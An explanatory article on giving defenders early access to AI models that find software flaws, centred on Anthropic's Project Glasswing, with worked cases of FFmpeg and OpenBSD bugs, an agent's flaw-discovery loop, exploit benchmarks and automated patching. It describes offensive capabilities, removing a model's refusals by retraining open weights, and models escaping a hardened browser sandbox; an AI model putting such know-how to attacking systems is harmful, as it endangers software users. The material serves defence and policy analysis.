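# Early access to frontier AI for defenders: can software be hardened before attackers have the same models?

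## What is the proposal, and what must one know about software flaws to judge it?

Early access for defenders means that an AI developer whose newest model is unusually good at finding software flaws gives it first to organisations that write or protect important software, and keeps it from the public for a time. The hope is that those organisations will repair their software before criminals or hostile states get a model that can find the same flaws.

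The idea of giving defenders early access is older than 2026, but it became a large practical experiment on 7 April of that year, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that Anthropic did this because the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and because the company expected other actors to have similar models before long. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that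 Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) likened the restriction to the "responsible disclosure" that security researchers have long urged on anyone who finds a flaw. The comparison is useful but imperfect. To see where it fails, one must know what happens to a flaw between the day a programmer creates it and the day it no longer poses a risk.

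### The life of one flaw

FFmpeg is a free software library that encodes and decodes video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) traces one of its flaws to 2003, when FFmpeg gained support for the H.264 video format. The format divides each frame into slices, and the new code kept a table of which slice each small block of the picture belonged to. It marked blocks that didn't belong to a slice yet with the placeholder number 65,535. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice number came near the placeholder, and this bug, or mistake in the code, was harmless for seven years.

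In 2010 somebody reorganised the code, which turned the bug into a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. An attacker could now build a video frame with 65,536 slices, one of which would have the same number as the placeholder. When FFmpeg reached that slice, it would treat a nonexistent block as a real neighbour, write data outside the memory reserved for it, and crash.

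Human reviewers missed this flaw in FFmpeg for sixteen years. Fuzzers, which are programs that feed software millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes, missed it too. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. Mythos Preview found the flaw in early 2026, along with a number of others, in several hundred runs over FFmpeg's code that cost roughly ten thousand dollars in total.

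Anthropic then reported it to FFmpeg's maintainers, the people who look after the code. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the vendor or maintainer first and publishes the details only after a fix exists or a deadline has passed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the industry norm as 90 days with a possible 30-day extension, and explains that the deadline should allow enough time to write a fix but be short enough to make the vendor start. Anthropic allows itself at most 90 days plus 45. While it waits, it publishes cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short string computed from the text of a finding. It doesn't reveal the finding, but it lets outsiders check later that the company had it when it claimed to.

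The maintainers wrote a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and Anthropic described the flaw publicly on 7 April. Disclosed flaws usually also receive a *CVE*, a standard public identifier. A patch protects a system only once somebody installs it, and FFmpeg is built into many other products, whose makers must adopt the new version and send it to their users.

Publication also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the software before and after the patch, a technique called *patch diffing*, and the change often reveals the flaw. An attacker must then write an *exploit*, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to cause harm or gain access. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview write exploits for already patched flaws from little more than a CVE identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed them. Writing each exploit used to take a skilled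 researcher days or weeks.

An attacker can therefore exploit a flaw before it is patched, by finding it independently, or afterward, by learning about it from the patch before users install it. A vulnerability that attackers know or use before the vendor has a fix is a *zero-day*. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, so its "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" are not evidence of thousands of attacks. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. We can't tell whether anyone else noticed it between 2010 and 2026, because reading public code leaves no trace.

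### From withholding a flaw to withholding a model

Landolt and colleagues name three conditions under which coordinated disclosure protects people. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. Capable AI models make each condition harder to meet. If one team can search FFmpeg for flaws at a cost of ten thousand dollars, another team with the same model can do so too and will probably find some of the same flaws. Landolt and colleagues report that the time from patch to exploit has already fallen from days or weeks to hours.

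Early access addresses this by having the developer hold back the tool that finds flaws, as well as the details of any particular flaw. The comparison with responsible disclosure is weaker here for two reasons. One vendor can fix a single reported flaw with one patch, but withholding a model leaves many vendors to repair flaws that nobody has found yet. The developer also has no control over when somebody else finishes training an equally good model, whereas a researcher who reports a flaw chooses when to publish it.

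The case for early access needs five premises.

1. A leading developer sees the capability first, and recognises it. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues describe the skill as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer therefore has to go looking for it, and a less careful one could release a similar model without having looked. (See *Does the least cautious developer set the length of the head start?*)

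2. The skill that attacks also defends. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* puts it this way: a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its vulnerabilities. That seems right, but attack and defence need not improve in step. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was already good at finding flaws and very poor at exploiting them. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser it built working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, where Mythos Preview did so 181 times. (See *How do AI models find vulnerabilities, and how good are they?* and *Why would a head start help defenders at all?*)

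3. Defenders can act on it in time. On the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. The search had been running for only about a month, and Anthropic had human experts check the most severe findings before it reported them, so the figure is weak evidence that repair will stay slow. It does show where the queue forms. (See *What turns a found flaw into a protected system?*, *Who gets early access, and on what terms?*, *Has early access made software safer so far?* and *Who is left without access, and does that weaken defence?*)

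4. Attackers lack the capability meanwhile. This cannot mean that attackers lack AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had already noted in February that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in real cyber operations. The premise is about one level of capability, that of the withheld model. (See *How soon do attackers get comparable models?* and *Can leaks, theft or misuse end the head start early?*)

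5. The repairs still matter afterwards. Anthropic hopes for "a durable advantage" for defenders. A flaw that somebody has removed does stay removed, but programmers keep writing new code with new flaws in it, and a later model may find old ones that Mythos Preview missed. (See *Does hardening last once everyone has the same models?*)

If all five hold, what remains is mostly a comparison of two lengths of time: how long defenders need in order to find, repair and install, and how long attackers have to wait. (See *Is the head start long enough?*)

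Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use them to clean up code before it ships. They expect the danger to come during the transition. Their one precedent is the fuzzer. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did, but today fuzzers help protect a large share of open-source software. The comparison is imperfect, because a fuzzer only produces a crash and a human expert must work out what can be done with it, while Mythos Preview can often do that part as well.

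### Where the idea came from

The first well-known attempt by an AI developer to gain time in this way came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of malicious uses. GPT-2 could write text but could not hack anything. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The company then released four sizes of the model over nine months, the largest last. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

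GPT-2 also showed the main weakness of a staged release, which is that other groups can build the same model before the release is complete. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model before OpenAI released it. Nobody found any harm from this at the time, and OpenAI kept to its original release plan to give later developers a test case. Outside partners studied the model's risks while everyone else waited, but the scheme gave no particular group a tool for protecting anyone.

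Companies were already selling access to models without handing them over when *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory. An AI model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers and lets users send requests to it, they get the tool without the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer can decide who uses the model and for what, monitor how they use it, and withdraw access, which it cannot do once it has published the file. Shevlane thought that releasing only part of the information was no substitute, because no amount of "how to" knowledge would let users do good with it but not harm. Project Glasswing's partners have this kind of structured access to Mythos Preview, through Anthropic's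 interface or those of large cloud companies.

Why a developer should expect to be first, and why its lead should run out, is the subject of Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write the performance $p$ of a model as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on computing power for training, $f_h$ converts money into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. Two things follow. A fixed sum buys a better model each year, which keeps the biggest spenders in front. And any fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more and more people can reach it. One image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost about $5 in 2021.

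Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at the companies that spend the most, and spread later. Pilz and colleagues call the interval a "critical period" and suggested using it much as Anthropic later did, by having advanced models find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They also listed ways this could fail. The leading company may not notice the capability, may publish the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), or may have them stolen. Performance may also level off, so that extra spending adds little and followers catch up. In some fields, with biotechnology as their main example, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a better model does not help.

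In the same year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, named the broader attitude "defensive acceleration". In his view, societies should speed up technologies that protect people, including secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. This gave the effort a direction, since time alone doesn't fix flaws. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he asked what to do if AI outpaces the defences and proposed, as a last resort, a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power.

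Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) turned that direction into a research question in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They asked how to reduce the harm from a *given* level of spread, because controlling the spread of advanced models becomes less feasible once many developers can build them. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner combined this question with the dynamics that Pilz and colleagues had described, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". She argues that trying to keep a fixed capability out of the wrong hands permanently is hopeless, because a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Society can still lengthen the buffer somewhat, by delaying the spread or forecasting the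 capability sooner, and then use that time intensively to adapt.

Much of the work Toner wants done in that time has little to do with AI. It includes teaching infrastructure operators what is coming and planning for recovery after large attacks. She acknowledges that the plan could fail if the buffer is too short, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

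The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turned the idea into a procedure. Its report *Asymmetry by Design* proposes "differential access", meaning that developers shape access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote lower-risk capabilities widely, control the distribution of those in the middle range, and refuse access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for a few selected defenders. Project Glasswing began close to the strict end of that range. A 2026 Lawfare article by the same writers compared Anthropic's decision to give access to a small group with the broader, tiered scheme of its rival OpenAI. It concluded that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity where organisations need it most.

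### When a head start begins and how it can end

A *head start* is the time during which selected defenders can use a level of AI capability that attackers cannot. It is narrower than Toner's buffer, which begins as soon as people can clearly forecast the capability. A hospital can start preparing once there is a forecast, but defenders cannot use a model to search code for flaws until the model exists.

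A defender's head start begins when it gets working access, which need not be the day of the announcement. Many Glasswing partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so their head start will be at least eight weeks shorter than the first partners', whenever it ends. An organisation without access has no head start of its own, though it benefits when others patch software it runs.

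A head start is defined by a level of capability, so each stronger model can start a new one without extending the old one. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 to verified security professionals, but this does not stop attackers from reaching the level of Mythos Preview. A defender with the newer model may still be able to stay ahead of an attacker with the older one. Toner thinks this can work "to some extent in some cases".

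Three events could end a head start, in any order.

One is a safeguarded public release of a comparable model. The model stays *closed*, meaning users reach it only through an interface its developer controls, and *safeguards* limit harmful use. The model refuses some requests, automatic classifiers block others, and staff monitor accounts. Anthropic said from the beginning that it eventually wanted to release models of this class to everyone in this form. Such a release ends the selected defenders' privileged access, but attackers can use only the capabilities that the safeguards fail to block, so defenders may keep part of their head start. Anthropic evidently thinks they do, because in October it still reserved versions with reduced blocking for professionals it had vetted.

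The release of a comparable *open-weight* model would end the defenders' head start more completely. Anyone can download such a model, run it and modify it, including by retraining it until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Developers also don't always control when the weights become public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. It is hard to judge whether an open-weight model is comparable. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could both find serious flaws but differed greatly in their ability to exploit them, so an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview on general coding tests may not match it in carrying out attacks.

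The remaining event, attackers' actual use of the capability, is the one that matters for harm. It can come before any release, if someone steals the model, misuses a legitimate account or trains a comparable model in secret. It can also come well after release, if attackers are slow to change methods that still work. It is also hard to date. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for attackers' use of AI comes from security analyses by AI companies, and a company can monitor only the models it hosts, not one running on an attacker's own machines. Defenders may well learn that this kind of head start is over some time after it has ended.

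## How do AI models find vulnerabilities, and how good are they?

Anthropic used a simple setup to find the flaws that led to Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. There they started an *agent*, a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step. In a one-paragraph prompt, they asked it, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. The agent then worked without human intervention in almost every case.

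### The discovery loop

An agent that looks for flaws goes through roughly these steps, often many times over:

1. It reads the source code and guesses where the program might fail, for instance where it copies data whose length a stranger on the internet can choose.
2. It builds the program, usually with a memory checker, a tool that stops the program and reports the spot when it touches memory it shouldn't.
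3. It writes an input that ought to trigger the failure and runs the program on it.
4. It looks at what happened. A crash or a report from the memory checker supports the guess. If nothing goes wrong, the agent adds debugging output, revises the guess or drops it.
5. It cuts the input down to the smallest one that still causes the failure, so that a maintainer can see the cause.
6. It writes a report with the input and instructions for reproducing the failure, or reports that it found nothing.

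Agents with the same prompt would tend to find the same flaw, so Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a different file, starting with those most likely to contain interesting flaws. To identify these, they first had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet may get a 5. Finally, another copy of the model reviewed each report and filtered out flaws that were real but too obscure to matter.

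A fuzzer mostly varies its inputs at random, so it rarely triggers a failure that needs several unusual conditions at once. An agent can work out those conditions from the code. One example is the oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe, which remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The flaw concerns TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to make sure data arrives. The sender numbers the data, and the receiver acknowledges what it has received. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, so the sender keeps a list of the gaps between them. When an acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes the gaps it fills and, if needed, adds a new gap to the end of the list.

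Mythos Preview found that OpenBSD checked whether the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but not whether the start was. This was harmless by itself, but the model then found a second mistake. If one acknowledgement deleted the only gap in the list and also called for a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed. For that to happen, the start of the range had to be both below one number and above a larger one. This would be impossible with ordinary numbers, but TCP's numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD's way of comparing them works only when they are fairly close together. Since nothing checked the start of the range, an attacker could choose a number so far away that both comparisons came out true. The machine would then write to an invalid address and crash.

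A careful reader of the code could spot each of these mistakes, but it takes patience to see that they fit together. Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand searches over OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and those searches also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The flaw was the most serious they found in OpenBSD, and it lets an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it.

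### Which flaws suit the loop

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are both *memory-safety* flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, where programmers have to prevent this themselves. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of it automatically, but code that deals directly with hardware still has to handle raw memory. Mythos Preview found a flaw in such code, in a program that isolates cloud customers who share a machine, but couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit.

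These flaws suit the loop because the agent can reliably check whether it is right. A language model can easily write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist, but faking a crash that anyone can reproduce is harder. Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 reports of flaws found by the older Claude Opus 4.6, and every one turned out to be a real bug.

A missing authorisation check gives no such signal. Suppose a hospital's website shows patients their records, and a patient who changes a number in the page's address sees someone else's. The program has run as written, without crashing or misusing memory, so the memory checker reports nothing. To recognise the flaw, the agent must know that the hospital meant patients to see only their own records, and that rule may not appear anywhere in the code.

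Models can still find flaws of this kind, especially where the rule is explicit. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, discovered that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, which tested the model together with OpenAI, describes how the model tried the method on its own test databases before applying it to the target message. The phone's separate permissions for reading and writing made the rule explicit in this case, but violations of a hospital's unwritten policy would be harder to find.

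Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety flaws partly because their team had experience with them and could check the results. Anthropic's published examples therefore lean towards flaws that are easy to verify, and they don't show that models are good only at finding those.

### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

In November 2024 Google reported that Big Sleep, an agent built by its Project Zero security team and its DeepMind laboratory, had found a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. The agent had a hint about where to look, because it started from recent changes to the code and looked for related mistakes that the programmers might have left behind.

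The following year, security researcher Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he sent the model questions without using an agent. But he was already auditing that part of the kernel by hand, so he knew which code to ask about.

As late as February 2026, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues wrote in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents "may not routinely discover new zero-day vulnerabilities". They gave 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, a test in which the model must trigger a known flaw in a whole software project. This is hard because the agent has to find the weak spot and then construct an input that passes every check on the way to it. Their figure was already going out of date when they published it, and Epoch AI,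 a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 74% for Opus 4.6 in its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Mythos Preview reduced how much a person had to know about security to produce an exploit. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked it one evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit the next morning.

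### What the tests measure

Most public tests measure whether a model can *exploit* a flaw, and often begin by describing the flaw to it. The differences matter when one compares scores. According to Epoch AI and, for FrontierCyber, Irregular, the main tests work like this:

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 old flaws | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the patched one |
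| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with the usual protections on | Steps up a ladder of 16 abilities, ending with running any code the attacker likes |
| ExploitGym | Descriptions of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, with the usual protections off | Running any code the attacker likes |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a simulated company network | Steps completed out of 32, ending with control of the network |
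| FrontierCyber | Current software and devices, with no planted flaw | Reaching a stated goal, by a new flaw or a known one |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently of Anthropic, using "capture the flag" exercises in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

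The same evaluation used The Last Ones, a multi-step task that AISI expects would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit.

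AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. This version also completed AISI's other simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model in the spring, took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. OpenAI reports 2 out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 7 out of 10 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

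AISI also estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is unclear by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

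Mythos Preview, a restricted model, scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) takes these scores from OpenAI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Mythos Preview's lead over the public models is substantial, but ExploitBench only measures how well models turn known flaws into attacks.

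The gap did not last long, and by September GPT-6 Astra was scoring 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the model may have seen these flaws during training, a problem known as contamination, so OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that repeats OpenAI's figures, gives 39.0% for Astra on the new set and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because experts knew or strongly suspected that the original 41 flaws would let an attacker run code, and some of the new ones may not. During the test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it cannot have memorised.

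FrontierCyber avoids most of this problem because it uses current products. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category. Astra solved 30% of the "medium" challenges and 39% of the "hard" ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty don't match the results very well, and the total is probably more informative than the breakdown by difficulty.

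Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But OpenAI gave the model its highest risk rating, "Critical", partly because in expert-led tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's post does not report how much the experts steered the model or how many attempts it needed, and either could explain why its findings differ from Irregular's.

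OpenAI introduced a model trained specifically for security research in *GPT-6 Cyber*, a post of 5 November 2026. By OpenAI's account, the model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. It also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

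The new model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws can be exploited in the required way, so the model solved perhaps three quarters of what was possible. It did worse at testing websites without seeing their source code, where it found 40.3% of the flaws. That fits the idea that models do best when they can read the code and check their guesses against a crash, but the model had neither aid in this test, so the result doesn't show which matters more.

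### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models. *Against credulous AI hype* argues for reading their release documents as advertising, which need not be false but deserves considerable scepticism. Rob Wiblin, answering critics who found his own coverage too alarmist, put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* In May, Schneier (2026) raised a more specific objection in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noting that the public could already use GPT-5.5.

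Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked equal to many people. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one. Several of the tests were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, revealed the difference.

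The case is weaker for discovery. No good public test still had room for higher scores. The number of serious flaws disclosed by large companies rose sharply after April, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

The security start-up AISLE tried something close to this and reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. However, AISLE gave the models the relevant pieces of code in isolation, and most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. One could instead show a cheap model every piece of a program in turn, but then false alarms become the problem. If a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) and one is flawed, a model that recognises the flaw but also flags one sound function in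 twenty will raise about 500 false alarms, all of which somebody has to check.

The sceptics' best real-world case is curl, a data-transfer library that is among the most heavily audited code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that were not vulnerabilities. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project already used. This is good evidence that a team that has used those older tools diligently may gain little from the new model. It is weaker evidence about the many projects that have never used such tools. The result could also mean either that the model is no better at searching or that curl has few flaws left to find.

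One of Anthropic's own tests compares discovery more directly, because each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale of severity. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also reached the top grade, complete control over what the program does next, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. These are Anthropic's figures, and a run with Mythos Preview, the newer model, may have cost more. If they are roughly right, Mythos Preview is a little over twice as good at finding crashes and can sometimes exploit them, which Opus 4.6 did not manage in this test.

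Epoch AI similarly considers Mythos Preview very good at finding flaws, perhaps comparable to an elite human researcher, but thinks earlier models were already very good too. It believes the practical gain is fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Anthropic's data lend this some support. The company hired human experts to check 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

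The head start that selected defenders gained in April was probably modest for finding flaws, because attackers could already search for them with good public models. It was larger for proving that a flaw is dangerous. Such proof helps defenders decide what to fix first, but attackers can also use it to exploit the flaw.

### A test is not a defended network

An agent in a container can fail a thousand times and lose only money. On a company's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and someone may cut the attacker off. An outside attacker also has to get in first, often without the source code of the systems in the way, and may need more than one flaw. In work for Irregular, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's code engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the *sandbox*, which normally keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. An attack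 on an ordinary browser would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

AISI's simulated networks leave out many of these obstacles. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside the network, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

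Models may also be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's short exercises, the average success rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra, while the rate for evasion rose from 51% to 52%.

Better protection alone no longer stops the newest models from taking over a network in a simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a more secure network in every run they completed, even though no route in had been planted. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the network still had no security team to respond.

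## What turns a found flaw into a protected system?

Once a model reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm it is real, check that nobody has already reported it, decide how urgent it is, write a patch, test it, ship it and install it. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), a post by Trail of Bits, a security company that repairs open-source software with OpenAI, calls finding the bugs "the easy part" and argues that the demanding work now comes afterwards.

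### Confirming, sorting and ranking reports

Removing duplicate reports is the easiest step to automate. According to Trail of Bits, even simple AI tools do it well, particularly if they compare the lines of code that each report concerns. Cruder comparisons can discard real flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a function with five separate memory flaws that differed only by line number, and some automated systems counted them as one.

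False alarms and exaggerated severity are harder to deal with. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless they have explicit criteria. Mythos Preview's ratings held up much better when Anthropic's experts checked them, probably because most were for memory-safety flaws, where the type of crash indicates the severity fairly well.

For many other flaws, the severity depends on which attacks the project is meant to withstand. The maintainers of PyCA, a widely used set of cryptography tools for Python, had written this down, and Trail of Bits got far fewer false alarms when its models could consult the document. One maintainer the company quotes in *From the maintainers* complains that other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

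Somebody who knows the project therefore has to explain its rules, though not for every report. For now, people also check the individual reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer. Similarly, according to the *Glasswing initial update*, Anthropic's staff or an outside firm reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix.

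### How a system writes and tests a patch

The most thorough public record of automated repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final with systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. Zhang and colleagues studied the code of all seven and found that they repaired flaws in much the same way:

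1. The system starts with an input that triggers the flaw and the memory checker's report of the crash.
2. It looks for the root cause, which may be far from the place where the program crashed.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The system builds the changed program and runs the triggering input again. The crash should be gone.
5. In most cases it also runs the project's own tests, to see whether the change broke anything else.
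6. If a check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

Some teams also fuzzed the patched program briefly, or had another model judge whether the change addressed the cause. *The History Is the Detector*, a 2026 paper, describes a system that also removes the patch and reruns the triggering input, and the crash must return. This makes it less likely that the crash disappeared for some unrelated reason. All 23 of the system's patches passed, and the median patch changed eight lines. But only 11 of them were for an independent software project, and the researchers relied on the agent's own account of the results.

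CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind, uses a wider set of tools. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists a debugger, fuzzing, mathematical solvers and a second language model that compares the old code with the new. In one example, the crash report pointed to a write beyond the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file.

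All of this works best when there is a crash to reproduce. If the flaw is a missing permission check, the system may have no triggering input to replay in step 4. Three of the finalists attempted patches without such an input, but they limited how many of these patches they submitted and held them until later because they expected more of them to be wrong.

### Why a patch that passes can still be wrong

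Suppose a program crashes on any image more than 65,535 pixels wide, and the crash was found with an image 70,000 pixels wide. A patch that rejects only images exactly 70,000 pixels wide would probably pass every existing test, but an image 70,001 pixels wide would still crash the program. A patch that rejects everything wider than 10,000 pixels would remove the flaw, but the program could no longer open large panoramas. If none of the tests used a panorama, this patch would pass too.

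Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the automatic checks, whether or not it is correct (*PatchIsland*, 2026). To measure how often plausible patches are wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair agents the inputs that trigger the final's 63 planted flaws. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then checked the patches by hand and found that 20 of the 53 plausible patches from one agent were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from the other.

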